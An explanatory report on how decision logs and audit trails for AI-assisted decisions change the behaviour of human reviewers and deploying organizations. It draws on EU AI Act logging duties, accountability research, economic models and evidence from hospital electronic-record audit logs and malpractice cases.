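# How comprehensive audit trails change the behaviour of the people and organizations deploying AI

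## What is an AI audit trail, and who can read it?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of the actions taken in a system and who or what took them, which an organization keeps so that someone can check it later. Banks, hospitals and stock exchanges kept such records long before they used AI. Now that many organizations let AI systems recommend whom to hire or which insurance claims to refuse, lawmakers and standards bodies increasingly expect a similar record of those decisions. A decision log is an audit trail of individual AI-assisted decisions. For each decision, it records the input, the model version, the output, what a person did with the output and any reason they gave.

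The deployer is the organization that uses an AI system in its own work, and the provider is the company that built it. An operator is a person inside the deployer who configures the system or works with its output. An override is an operator's decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

People who favour decision logs usually hope that operators will behave differently, that decisions will improve and that outsiders will see more. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, an operator may slow down and still reach the same wrong answer, or a regulator may receive complete records of decisions that are no better than before.

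### A claim denied in nine seconds

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to sort claims. A patient claims for a knee operation. The system compares the claim with the policy and the medical notes and recommends denial, because the notes mention no physiotherapy. The recommendation appears on a reviewer's screen at 14:02:10. At 14:02:19 the reviewer clicks "accept", and the insurer sends the patient a denial letter.

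There is no agreed format for recording such an event. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveys more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions, finds none that covers the model, the policy rules, the links between systems and the human side together, and proposes a new format to fill the gap. MedLog, a proposal from medicine, has had more use. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a record with nine core fields and reports on four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. MedLog can also cover administrative work such as claims. The table below applies MedLog's fields to the knee operation and adds the human action and the stated reason, which Solozobov's format treats separately.

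| Field | Entry for this claim | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, time of the request | Employer: how many claims reach each reviewer in an hour |
| Model | Name, version, settings | Model: whether this version denies more claims than the last one. Employer: who changed the settings, and when |
| User | Reviewer's staff number and role | Reviewer: identity. Employer: whether it gave the job to someone with the right training |
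| Target | Claim number | The link to the medical file and to any later appeal |
| Inputs | Claim form, policy terms, medical notes | Model: whether it worked from incomplete or old information |
| Internal artifacts | Confidence score, policy clause retrieved | Model: how sure it was, and on what basis |
| Output | "Deny: no physiotherapy" | Model: its advice before any human touched it |
| Human action | Accepted at 14:02:19 | Reviewer: nine seconds, no override. Employer: the pace of work it tolerates |
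| Stated reason | Blank | Reviewer: no independent grounds on file. Employer: a form that lets people skip the question |
| Outcome | Denial reversed on appeal | All of them: the decision did not stand |
| Feedback | None | Reviewer: no complaint about the tool, or no habit of making one |

One record of this kind proves little. A reviewer who accepts a denial in nine seconds may have read nothing, or may have studied the same file that morning and been waiting for the system to catch up. But if a thousand records show everyone in the department accepting denials within ten seconds, the log is evidence more about the employer's workload targets than about one person's diligence.

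Pooled records also expose model faults that no single user could notice. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged 223,840 predictions by an early-warning model for 212 patients. Among patients who were within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of the latest laboratory result rose from under 2 hours to over 22. A doctor might have thought a patient was improving when the score had fallen because the data were old.

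An audit trail can easily omit the nine seconds between the system's output and the reviewer's response. Solozobov's format has an optional field for this interval, but only in the block on overrides. When a reviewer accepts a recommendation, the format requires an entry that no override occurred and does not allow the timestamp that an override would carry. The reviewer's identity and reasons are compulsory if the insurer classes the denial as a human decision, but not if it classes the denial as the model's and the reviewer accepts it. The insurer chooses the classification when it sets up the software, before the claim arrives.

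Ordinary engineering choices can have the same effect. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed an open-source logging tool in about 32 person-hours, both to find bugs and to prepare for European law. Its developers could then trace the model's inputs and outputs, but the tool tracked use by client organization, so it could not show which individual had checked a result. Identifying individuals would have meant rebuilding part of the login and logging architecture, and might have created privacy problems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs generally concentrate on inputs, outputs and errors, and leave out how people exercised oversight and who was responsible for the final decision. It supports this with a hypothetical hiring case and one public dispute, Moffatt v. Air Canada, so it is unclear how common the omission is.

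### Records from a system and records about it

Everything in the table comes from the system as it runs. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish such records from records about a system, which cover how an organization commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. For the insurer, these would include the pre-launch test results, the risk assessment, the reviewers' training manual and the minutes of the meeting where managers set a daily target.

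A reader who has only the log or only the minutes can seriously misjudge what happened. The log shows that the reviewer took nine seconds, so an investigator who had nothing else would probably blame the reviewer. The minutes might show that managers had set a target that left ten seconds for each claim, but they wouldn't show whether staff worked at that pace.

Chappidi and colleagues also distinguish between passive and active capture. In passive capture, the software automatically records details such as the time of the reviewer's click. Active capture depends on someone typing, as programmers do when they attach a note to each change in their code. Typed reasons take time to write, but they can include things the software doesn't capture automatically, for instance that the reviewer had phoned the surgeon. Individuals also have much more influence over typed reasons than over timestamps,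 and they choose their words knowing that somebody may read them.

Most organizations seem to rely on a mixture of automatic and manual records. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. 87% said their organization recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it still kept some records by hand, most often about the system's design and updates. The respondents came from an online recruitment panel and most had five years' experience or less, so the figures are a rough guide.

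### The readers

The reader is usually a colleague. In the same survey, 74% said their organization kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 65% to check that it worked or to find faults. Only 11% had received outside queries or challenges about their records. The insurer's supervisor can probably open the log at any time and sort reviewers by speed. An internal auditor checks the log less often, comparing a sample of claims with company policy.

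Article 21(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires a provider of a high-risk system to give authorities access, on reasoned request, to the automatic logs that the provider controls. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that this requirement and the logging duty itself start only in December 2027. Deployers will also have to cooperate with the authorities.

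The patient gets less access. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses to tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. European data protection law adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. The insurer writes that explanation afterwards, so a patient who wants to see the nine seconds in the log will usually need a regulator or a lawyer. A journalist has no general right to see a private insurer's log and depends on leaks, court files or, where the deployer is a public body, freedom-of-information law.

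The patient's lawyer can seek records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. Discovery is broadest in the United States. If the patient sues, the lawyer can ask for the log entry, for other denials that the same reviewer accepted in under ten seconds, and for the emails about the daily target. The insurer may object that a request is too broad or that a document contains confidential legal advice, and a judge will decide. The insurer can't refuse just because a record is embarrassing. Discovery risk is the chance that someone will demand a record in a lawsuit or investigation and use it against whoever kept it.

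Retention, the length of time an organization keeps a record before deleting it, determines whether the record still exists when someone demands it. Routine deletion is usually lawful and often sensible, since logs cost money to store and contain private information. But once an organization expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it must stop deleting relevant records, even those scheduled for deletion. This requirement is called a legal hold, and courts can penalize an organization that fails to preserve them after that point.

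Suppose the insurer deletes logs after six months and the patient sues in the eighth month. If the patient's lawyer wrote a threatening letter in the second month, the hold began then and the entry should still exist. If the insurer had no reason to expect a suit, the entry is gone and the insurer has probably done nothing wrong.

Design choices affect who can read a log, though designers sometimes make them for other reasons. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals store pointers to clinical data in MedLog instead of the data itself, which limits exposure and keeps the log separate from the legal medical record. They also describe keeping detailed traces for a short time and summaries for longer. Keeping the log separate does not by itself prevent a court from obtaining it, but nobody can read a trace that the hospital deleted on schedule before any dispute arose.

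### The duties as they stand

AI logging is now expected internationally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which treat traceability as a foundation for accountability. It also cites a framework from a Chinese standards committee under which operators of large-model services keep logs of system and user activity. It adds that AI agents, which call other software and act without waiting for a person at each step, need longer trails because a reader must reconstruct a chain of actions as well as an answer. California has its own rule for police reports that officers draft with AI.

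The European duties are the most explicit. They apply to high-risk systems, which are either systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification, or products covered by the safety laws in Annex I and safety components of such products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs: to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor it after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. It leaves the fields open for every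 other high-risk system, so Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include the reviewer's name or the nine seconds.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both set a minimum of six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions already subject to governance rules under EU financial law keep the logs with the documentation those rules require. Both articles cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and control may be split among several companies. The insurer, for example, may have bought its tool from a provider that built it on a third company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on a similar arrangement for hiring. They found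 that a provider in the middle of the chain may lack technical information it needs to show compliance, which weakens the deployer's oversight. Their checklist leaves the provider to decide which events to log, in how much detail, and how to protect the logs against tampering.

Keeping a log does not satisfy the duty of human oversight, which Articles 14 and 26(2) impose separately, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the letter of the logging rule and still be useless for judging whether oversight was possible. A good log can also count against the deployer. If an insurer's log accurately recorded ten thousand acceptances made in nine seconds each, it might be the best evidence that the insurer's human oversight was a formality.

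None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European draft standard on logging was still awaiting approval in late September 2026, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), and an international one had reached its final draft.

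The claims reviewer's tool may not fall under the Act even then. The insurance entry in Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends in August 2030. A private deployer that installs a high-risk system in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to keep a log of it under the Act.

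## Why would being recorded change what people do?

When a deployer keeps a log, by law or by choice, its operators know that somebody may later review what they did. Psychologists, economists, legal scholars and computer scientists have tried to explain how this might change behaviour. Their explanations lead to different predictions, and most hold only under certain conditions.

### Answering to an audience

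In psychology, accountability means expecting that you may have to justify your judgments to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability could reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It improved thinking mainly when people learned they would be accountable before forming an opinion, did not know their audience's view, and expected the audience to judge how they reached their decision.

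People who don't know what their audience wants to hear prepare best by first looking for flaws in their own reasoning, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". People who know the audience's view can avoid that effort by agreeing with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

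The claims reviewer in the insurance example knows about the log before opening a claim, so the timing is right. But the reviewer probably also knows that the supervisor wants them to meet the daily target and not to disagree with the system without good cause. If so, the log may only give the reviewer another reason to agree with the system.

The condition about how people reach decisions relies on a distinction from *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). Under process accountability, evaluators judge people on how they decided and give little weight to the result, and under outcome accountability they do the reverse. For example, an insurer could ask whether a reviewer read the medical notes, or count how many of the reviewer's denials survive appeal. Most organizations mix the two. A decision log probably shifts the mix towards process, because it records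 the steps immediately, while an appeal may take months.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which it led people to search more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and abandon failing projects sooner. But the experimenters usually didn't tell participants what counted as a good process. Employers have manuals and customs, so their staff can satisfy an evaluator by faithfully following a bad procedure. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, report the worry that process accountability decays into a "Potemkin-village" facade, put up to deflect awkward questions. Outcome accountability can fail too. When the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving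 them, at a cost to the company.

The experiment closest to typing a reason into a decision log is probably *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), in which 247 students rated people's work performance. Those who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate, but they also moved their ratings towards what they knew the evaluator expected. Other results are less encouraging. In three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability* (2011), holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment worked better than holding them accountable for the result when each clue added separately to the answer, but not when the clues mattered in combination. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify randomly selected judgments made participants less confident in those judgments but no more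 accurate. In a simulated meeting for *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led advertising professionals to stress information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

Accountability can also change decisions without improving them. Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless it helps people tell cases apart, it can only change which mistakes they make. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 valid claims and 50 invalid ones, and gets ten of each wrong. If a log makes the reviewer more afraid of being blamed for wrongful denials, the reviewer might, with no better judgment, wrongly deny only four valid claims but wrongly approve about twenty invalid ones. Patients might well prefer the new mix of errors, but an observer who counted only wrongful denials would mistake it for a great improvement in judgment.

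### Ten units of attention

Economists start from the fact that attention is limited. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

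Suppose the claims reviewer willingly gives ten units of attention a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they are divided. The log counts completed claims but doesn't show whether the reviewer read the medical notes. Both tasks matter to the insurer, so suppose the day's work is worth the units spent on completing claims multiplied by the units spent on reading. The insurer asks for an even split and gets 5 × 5 = 25.

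Now the insurer pays a bonus of 2 for each unit of attention spent on completing claims. Each unit takes the reviewer the same effort whichever task it goes to, and only completing claims earns a bonus, so the reviewer spends all of it on that. The reviewer also works harder. If working *t* units, where *t* is more than ten, places a burden of (*t* − 10)²/2 on the reviewer, the next unit adds *t* − 10 to that burden. The reviewer stops when this equals the bonus, at 12 units. The insurer now gets more effort and a log with more activity in it, but the value of the work is 12 × 0 = 0.

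Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential and attention moves freely between tasks, the best pay scheme of this type has no bonus. In practice, people usually shift their attention to measured tasks less completely, since most care somewhat about doing the job properly.

The result also depends on how the tasks interact. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both. For example, reviewers who must read the notes to write a convincing reason may read more once reasons count, but those who can paste in a stock phrase will not. The model is about pay, so a log should shift attention in this way only to the extent that someone attaches rewards or penalties, such as promotion or discipline, to what it shows.

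### When the manager can see the decision

In the bonus example, the employer does badly because it sees too little. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an employer can also do worse by seeing more. It distinguishes information about the consequences of an expert's action from information about the action itself, and finds that when the employer has information about the action, experts can be pushed to ignore what they know.

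Prat's abstract numerical example fits claims review. Half of all claims are valid, and half of all reviewers are skilled. A skilled reviewer recognizes every invalid claim but can only guess when a claim is valid. An unskilled reviewer guesses every time. Nobody, including the reviewers, knows who is skilled, and each reviewer wants only for the manager to think them skilled. If they all follow their own judgment, skilled reviewers are right three-quarters of the time and unskilled ones half the time, for an average of five-eighths.

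In the first case, the manager sees only whether each decision proved right. A correct decision raises the manager's estimate of the probability that the reviewer is skilled from 1/2 to 3/5, and a mistake lowers it to 1/3. Reviewers can look skilled only by being right, so they follow their own judgment.

If the manager can also see the decisions, denying an invalid claim raises the estimated chance that the reviewer is skilled to 2/3. Approving an invalid claim lowers it to zero, because a skilled reviewer would never do it. If the claim is valid, either decision leaves the estimate at 1/2. Denial can therefore help a reviewer's reputation and can't hurt it, so even a reviewer who thinks a claim is valid has a reason to deny it. Following one's own judgment is no longer stable, and reviewers settle on the same decision for every claim. They are right only half the time, and the manager can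 no longer learn who is skilled.

This happens only if one decision is much better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled reviewers also recognized at least three-quarters of valid claims, they could follow their own judgment while being watched, and the manager would learn more about them by watching. Prat also found that the fear of being proved wrong limits conformity. The more often the manager learns how decisions turned out, the safer it is for the manager to observe the decisions. A log that records every click is therefore riskier if it omits the results of appeals.

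When decisions are recorded, accepting the AI's recommendation could easily become the safe choice for a reviewer. Even a reviewer with doubts has a reason to accept if managers believe that good reviewers mostly agree with the system. The same wish to look good to managers could lead to needless overrides if they think real experts overrule the system.

Prat's reviewers care only about their reputation, which makes the effect look stronger than it would be among people who also care about patients. Real-world evidence for the effect is suggestive at best. Prat cites a finding that US pension funds, whose professional investors question managers about their strategy, earned lower returns than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly results. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) treats such distortions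 as a general problem in government, where making officials more answerable can lead them to serve the public worse.

### Holding back and fitting in

Legal scholars have mostly worried about chilling effects, in which people refrain from lawful and useful acts because someone might hold those acts against them. The idea comes from American free-speech law, where Youn (2013) defines it as government action indirectly deterring people from using their right to speak. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, attributed the effect to uncertainty. Courts make mistakes and legal rules are imprecise, so cautious people avoid even lawful acts that a court might judge unlawful. A reviewer might likewise stop making justified overrides for fear that an investigator will misread them later.

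Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that fear of legal or privacy harm explains too little, and that people who are unsure how to behave follow the social norm of their setting. Sometimes they stay silent, but more often they still speak and act, in a more conventional way. *The Conforming Effect* (2015) had already used social psychology to connect surveillance with conformity. Levy, in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, welcomed Penney's account and emphasised how unequal the people being observed are. A junior reviewer on a temporary contract may have more reason to fit in than a senior doctor.

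Testing the two accounts requires different measurements. If recording makes people afraid, researchers should find fewer overrides of the AI system or fewer questions to it. If recording makes people conform, they might override the system and ask it questions as often as before, but in more similar ways.

Penney's account also seems to conflict with the laboratory research. Lerner and Tetlock found that people think better when they are unsure what the audience wants, whereas Penney expects people who are unsure to conform. This may be because the experimenters removed the norms that participants could have fallen back on, while a workplace always has some. If so, uncertainty about who will read a log probably does less good in an office than in a laboratory.

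### Work rebuilt for the computer

All of these explanations assume that people know about the record and adjust to it. In *Surveillance and capture*, the computer scientist Philip Agre described a change that starts earlier, when an organization rearranges the work itself so that computers can track it. He called this "capture" and offered it as an alternative to the usual idea of surveillance as watching, modelled on Big Brother. *Changing Places* (Agre, 2001) uses the same idea to describe how systems analysts traditionally work.

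Agre divided capture into five phases, which the insurer would go through roughly as follows:

1. Analysis: someone studies claims review and breaks it into units, such as "open", "accept" and "override".
2. Articulation: designers decide how those units may follow one another. Agre called such rules a "grammar of action".
3. Imposition: the insurer makes reviewers work that way, through instructions and through a screen that offers no other buttons.
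4. Instrumentation: the software collects data on each step, and staff begin to organize their work around it.
5. Elaboration: managers store and analyse the records, combine them with others and adjust the work again.

Much of how people work can be lost when software limits what they can record. An experienced reviewer might once have set a doubtful claim aside and returned to it after talking to a surgeon. If the screen offers only "accept" and "override", the reviewer has to choose one or find a way around the software. The log will then show a clean series of decisions, partly because the insurer has removed the other options. Chappidi and colleagues apply this idea to records that organizations keep for accountability, and some employees in their survey resisted the practices that came with those records.

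Comparisons of behaviour before and after recording begins are hard to interpret, because employers often introduce new software, steps and targets along with the log. Staff may change their behaviour because they feel watched, or because the old way of working no longer exists.

### Five responses to look for

Suppose the insurer switches on its log and the average time between the system's output and the reviewer's click rises from nine seconds to forty. Reviewers may be reading the notes. They may be typing reasons to protect themselves, or phoning a colleague about doubts they would rather not put in writing. Or they may have learned that nine seconds looks bad and be leaving the claim open while they do something else. The timestamps alone don't show which of these is happening, and several may be happening at once.

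Organizations can respond similarly. A company may, for example, choose a setting that stores less, partly because a court could use the record against it.

| Response | What it means | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More care | People check more thoroughly before they decide | They consult more of the relevant information. If the extra care improves decisions, they also reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones |
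| Defensive documentation | People write the record mainly to protect themselves against later blame | Entries grow longer, more standardized or more self-justifying, while the checks behind them stay the same |
| Chilling effect | People refrain from lawful and useful acts because the log records them | Such acts become rarer than in a comparable group without a log, and do not turn up elsewhere |
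| Displacement | People move an activity to a channel, tool or moment that the log does not cover | The activity falls in the log and rises somewhere else, such as in phone calls or on personal accounts |
| Metric gaming | People change what the record shows without changing what it was meant to measure | The logged figure improves, but an independent measure of the same thing does not |

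## What did audit logs in electronic health records do to clinicians?

American hospitals have logged the use of electronic patient records for about two decades, so health care is one of the better places to look for changes in how people behave when their work is logged. The log is separate from the notes that doctors and nurses write. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the log shows who entered the system, when and from where, and which parts of a patient's record they viewed, changed or printed. Casual users never see it. If a doctor examines a patient at 11:00 but writes the note at 15:40 and dates it 11:00, the log will show 15:40.

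Federal privacy rules require audit logs for security, not for quality of care. The regulation, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires hospitals and other holders of electronic health data to have some means to "record and examine activity" in the systems that contain it. HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), guidance from the US health department, lists uses such as finding staff who looked at records improperly, detecting intruders and investigating breaches. Each organization decides what to log and how often to review it.

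People later found other uses for the logs. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* describes how researchers study physicians' work through the log instead of observing it in person. Lawyers can use the same entries to work out what a doctor had read before making a decision.

### An email the same night

The most direct evidence of deterrence concerns snooping, which the privacy rules were meant to stop. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access to Protected* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 staff who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified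 them as opening a record without a known work reason, and that this violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no warning. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

Four of the people who received the email (2%) committed another violation, compared with 90 of those who did not receive it (40%). Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, and in 313 of these they went back to the same patient's record.

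The log was running for both groups, so the trial tested only the effect of the warning. The 40% figure suggests that a lot of snooping can continue when nobody visibly acts on the log. People seem to have stopped because they learned that someone was reading it. But everyone in the trial had already opened a record improperly, so the trial couldn't measure how many of their colleagues the log had deterred from ever doing so.

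It is also unclear whether the email deterred staff by frightening them or by informing them of the rules. The hospital forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends or coworkers without written authorization, and some employees may not have known this. An employee who repeatedly opens one patient's record could be looking for gossip or could be worried about a parent. The monitoring system would probably have missed anyone who responded to the email by asking a colleague on the patient's ward to look instead.

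The difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the trial has weaknesses. It covered one hospital for seven months. Jiang and colleagues call it nonrandomized but also write that the staff who received emails were randomly selected, and their methods section contains a stray sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs. According to Protenus's 2022 summary of the study, Culbertson was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring.

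### Getting the log into court

Cynthia Gilbert went to a New York hospital in November 2013 with severe abdominal pain and vomiting, and told staff about earlier bowel obstructions. After five or six hours the hospital sent her home with a diagnosis of constipation. She died the next day of a twisted bowel. Her estate alleged that no doctor had evaluated her. The records the hospital handed over did not show whether the attending physician had reviewed her case, so the estate asked for the audit trail.

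In *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), a trial court in Monroe County ordered the hospital to produce the audit log. The hospital had objected that the log was irrelevant, that the estate was fishing for evidence, that nobody had questioned whether the notes were authentic, and that the log would miss anything the physician did away from the computer. The judge accepted the last point but held that the estate could use the log to question the physician about whether and when the physician had opened the record.

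A log like this can help either side. If the physician had opened the test results ten minutes before the discharge, the log would be evidence of a review that the notes didn't mention. If the log had no entry for the results, the physician could still testify that a nurse had described the case aloud, but would have to convince a jury.

The judge quoted a legal handbook's claim that "No one can escape the audit trail." Tewfik and colleagues are more cautious. Different companies' software records different details, researchers have found inaccuracies in the logs, and some clinical work is too complicated to reconstruct from clicks. Even an accurate timestamp can be ambiguous. If a doctor writes a note hours after an emergency, the defence may argue that the doctor was busy with the patient, and the patient's lawyer that the doctor was working out what to say.

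Patients' lawyers do not get the log automatically. In *Vargas v. Lee*, a patient developed gangrene after foot surgery and needed an amputation. The trial court refused to order the log because the patient had not adequately challenged the notes the hospital had already produced, but an appeal court allowed access in 2019. Tewfik and colleagues report that the patient eventually won, though it is unclear how much the log contributed. They also describe *Miller v. Sauberman et al* (2018), in which a man developed severe bed sores in a rehabilitation centre and the notes for a single day were inconsistent about whether he had any. The court ordered the centre to produce the log despite an estimated cost of $250,000.

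Under New York's usual test, set out in *Banker v Scherl* (2025), a patient must show "beyond mere conjecture" that the log holds relevant information that other sources can't supply. The patient pointed to gaps, inconsistent dates and a scan report that described him as a woman, and the judge ordered production of the log. Another 2025 New York decision sets a stricter standard for patients who want the log before trying other forms of discovery. These tests give hospitals a reason to keep notes that look complete and consistent, because patients who can't point to gaps will find it harder to obtain a log that might reveal them.

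Many hospitals use software that warns doctors about, for example, a dangerous combination of drugs. Logs record when a doctor dismisses a warning, a decision that closely resembles overriding an AI system. Tewfik and colleagues note that this entry can support a lawsuit if the patient then comes to harm. Doctors still dismiss a great many warnings, which Tewfik and colleagues attribute partly to poor design and to the number of trivial warnings. Logging has clearly not made doctors obey the software, though they might dismiss even more warnings without it.

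### Claims that end sooner

The best evidence tentatively suggests that hospitals with electronic records pay out on a smaller share of malpractice claims, the opposite of what we would expect if logs mainly helped patients to win. *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes* (Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan, 2020) studied 7,411 claims filed against 161 Florida hospitals between 1999 and 2007. It tested whether electronic records speed up claims by making it clearer what happened, or slow them down by giving lawyers more to read.

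Ransbotham and colleagues compared hospitals that adopted electronic records in different years. Suppose hospital A adopts them in 2003 and hospital B in 2004. If the average claim becomes 150 days shorter at A between 2002 and 2003, and 30 days shorter at B, the estimated effect is the difference, 120 days. The 30 days are subtracted to account for changes happening across Florida anyway. They also adjusted for the severity of the injury, the number of open claims in the county, and the hospital's size and finances, among other things.

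In the table below, a basic system includes a central store of clinical data and electronic nursing charts. An advanced system adds computerized orders and doctors' notes. Only the last column shows adjusted figures.

| System at the time of the injury | Claims per hospital per year | Abandoned by the patient | Closed without payment | Estimated change in time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
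| None | 4.85 | 7.8% | 18.6% | – |
| Basic | 5.85 | 23.1% | 31.2% | 141 days shorter (12%) |
| Advanced | 4.19 | 19.6% | 30.1% | 251 days shorter (22%) |

In an earlier draft based on a different sample, Ransbotham and colleagues reported a smaller reduction for advanced systems, about three months or 13%.

In percentage terms, the time savings were largest for claims that patients abandoned and claims settled before a lawsuit. More than nine in ten of those early settlements included a payment. Ransbotham and colleagues think that clearer records lead some patients' lawyers to judge a case hopeless and some hospitals to decide to pay quickly. If so, the same kind of record shows sooner that some clinicians were not at fault and that others were. The rise in abandoned and unpaid claims fits this explanation, but it comes from a raw comparison that doesn't adjust for differences between hospitals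 or changes over time.

The reduction appeared only in the year after adoption, which counts against the explanation that better-run hospitals chose to adopt first and also handled claims faster. A more serious problem for judging audit logs is that the study measured whether a hospital had an electronic system, not whether anyone looked at its log. Electronic notes are also easier to read and more complete than paper ones, and that alone could shorten a dispute. The results are mostly evidence about what outsiders could learn, and they don't show that clinicians behaved differently.

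A log can also damage a doctor's defence when the care was sound. *How to Keep the Chart From Becoming the Plaintiff's Best Witness* (Davenport, 2026) describes a patient who saw a family doctor about chest pain. The doctor's note included a normal heart tracing and a referral for a stress test. The patient had a heart attack before the test and sued. An expert witness supported the doctor, and the case looked defensible until the patient's lawyer obtained the log. It showed that the doctor had written and signed the whole note while the nurse was still taking the patient's vital signs. Davenport, a retired doctor and trial lawyer, warns that jurors who start to doubt a doctor's honesty may also doubt every medical decision.

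Insurers' figures link documentation failures in general to malpractice payments. Candello's *National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024) covers more than 65,000 American malpractice cases that closed between 2014 and 2023. One in five involved at least one documentation failure, such as an altered record or missing reasons for a decision. Candello's *For the Record* (2024) reports that the odds of a payment were 140% higher in these cases. In surgery, 53% of cases with a documentation problem ended in payment, compared with 31% of the rest.

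Poor notes probably don't account for the whole gap. Half of the cases with documentation problems involved death or a severe injury, compared with 41% of the others, and clinicians who keep careless notes may also treat patients carelessly. The figures also measure faults in the notes, not how often a log decided a case. The most obvious link to audit logs is altered records, which Ghaith, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, also found among the documentation problems in malpractice suits. A log can reveal an alteration that wouldn't be visible in the finished note.

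### Writing for the defence

Clinicians wrote defensively long before they had audit logs. When anaesthetists kept paper records, they chose which blood pressure and pulse readings to write down. Real readings fluctuate, but Tewfik and colleagues describe how some anaesthetists produced suspiciously smooth lines, known as "train tracks", which passed as evidence of a well-run anaesthetic. Automatic recording made this smoothing much harder. When hospitals introduced it, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation worried that lawyers would blame any bad outcome on the newly visible variation. Around the same time, it also argued that an unbiased record could help refute claims of negligence.

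Clinicians can still use free text to protect themselves, and they readily admit to doing so. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a 2024 review of qualitative studies, found that writing more was the change in practice clinicians mentioned most often. One said, "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself." Participants feared lawsuits and felt that correct paperwork was taking time from care, especially emotional support. But the review also found that targets and official guidance increased the paperwork. Such studies are good evidence that clinicians sometimes write to protect themselves, but they can't show how much of a typical note this explains. The fear they report is also of lawsuits in general, which clinicians would still have without audit logs.

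Notes have grown longer. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.7 million notes from one academic medical centre in Oregon. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Over the same period, the share of a typical note that repeated what the same author had written at the patient's previous visit rose from about 48% to 59%. In 2018 clinicians typed only 29% of the text, while 56% came from templates and 15% was copied. These figures predate the use of AI scribes to draft notes from recorded consultations.

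The longer and more standardized entries are consistent with defensive documentation but don't prove it. The centre had used the same electronic record system since 2005–2006, so the arrival of a log can't explain growth that continued until 2018, although clinicians may have become more aware of the log over time. Rule and colleagues did not measure motives, and at least two other causes could explain much of the growth.

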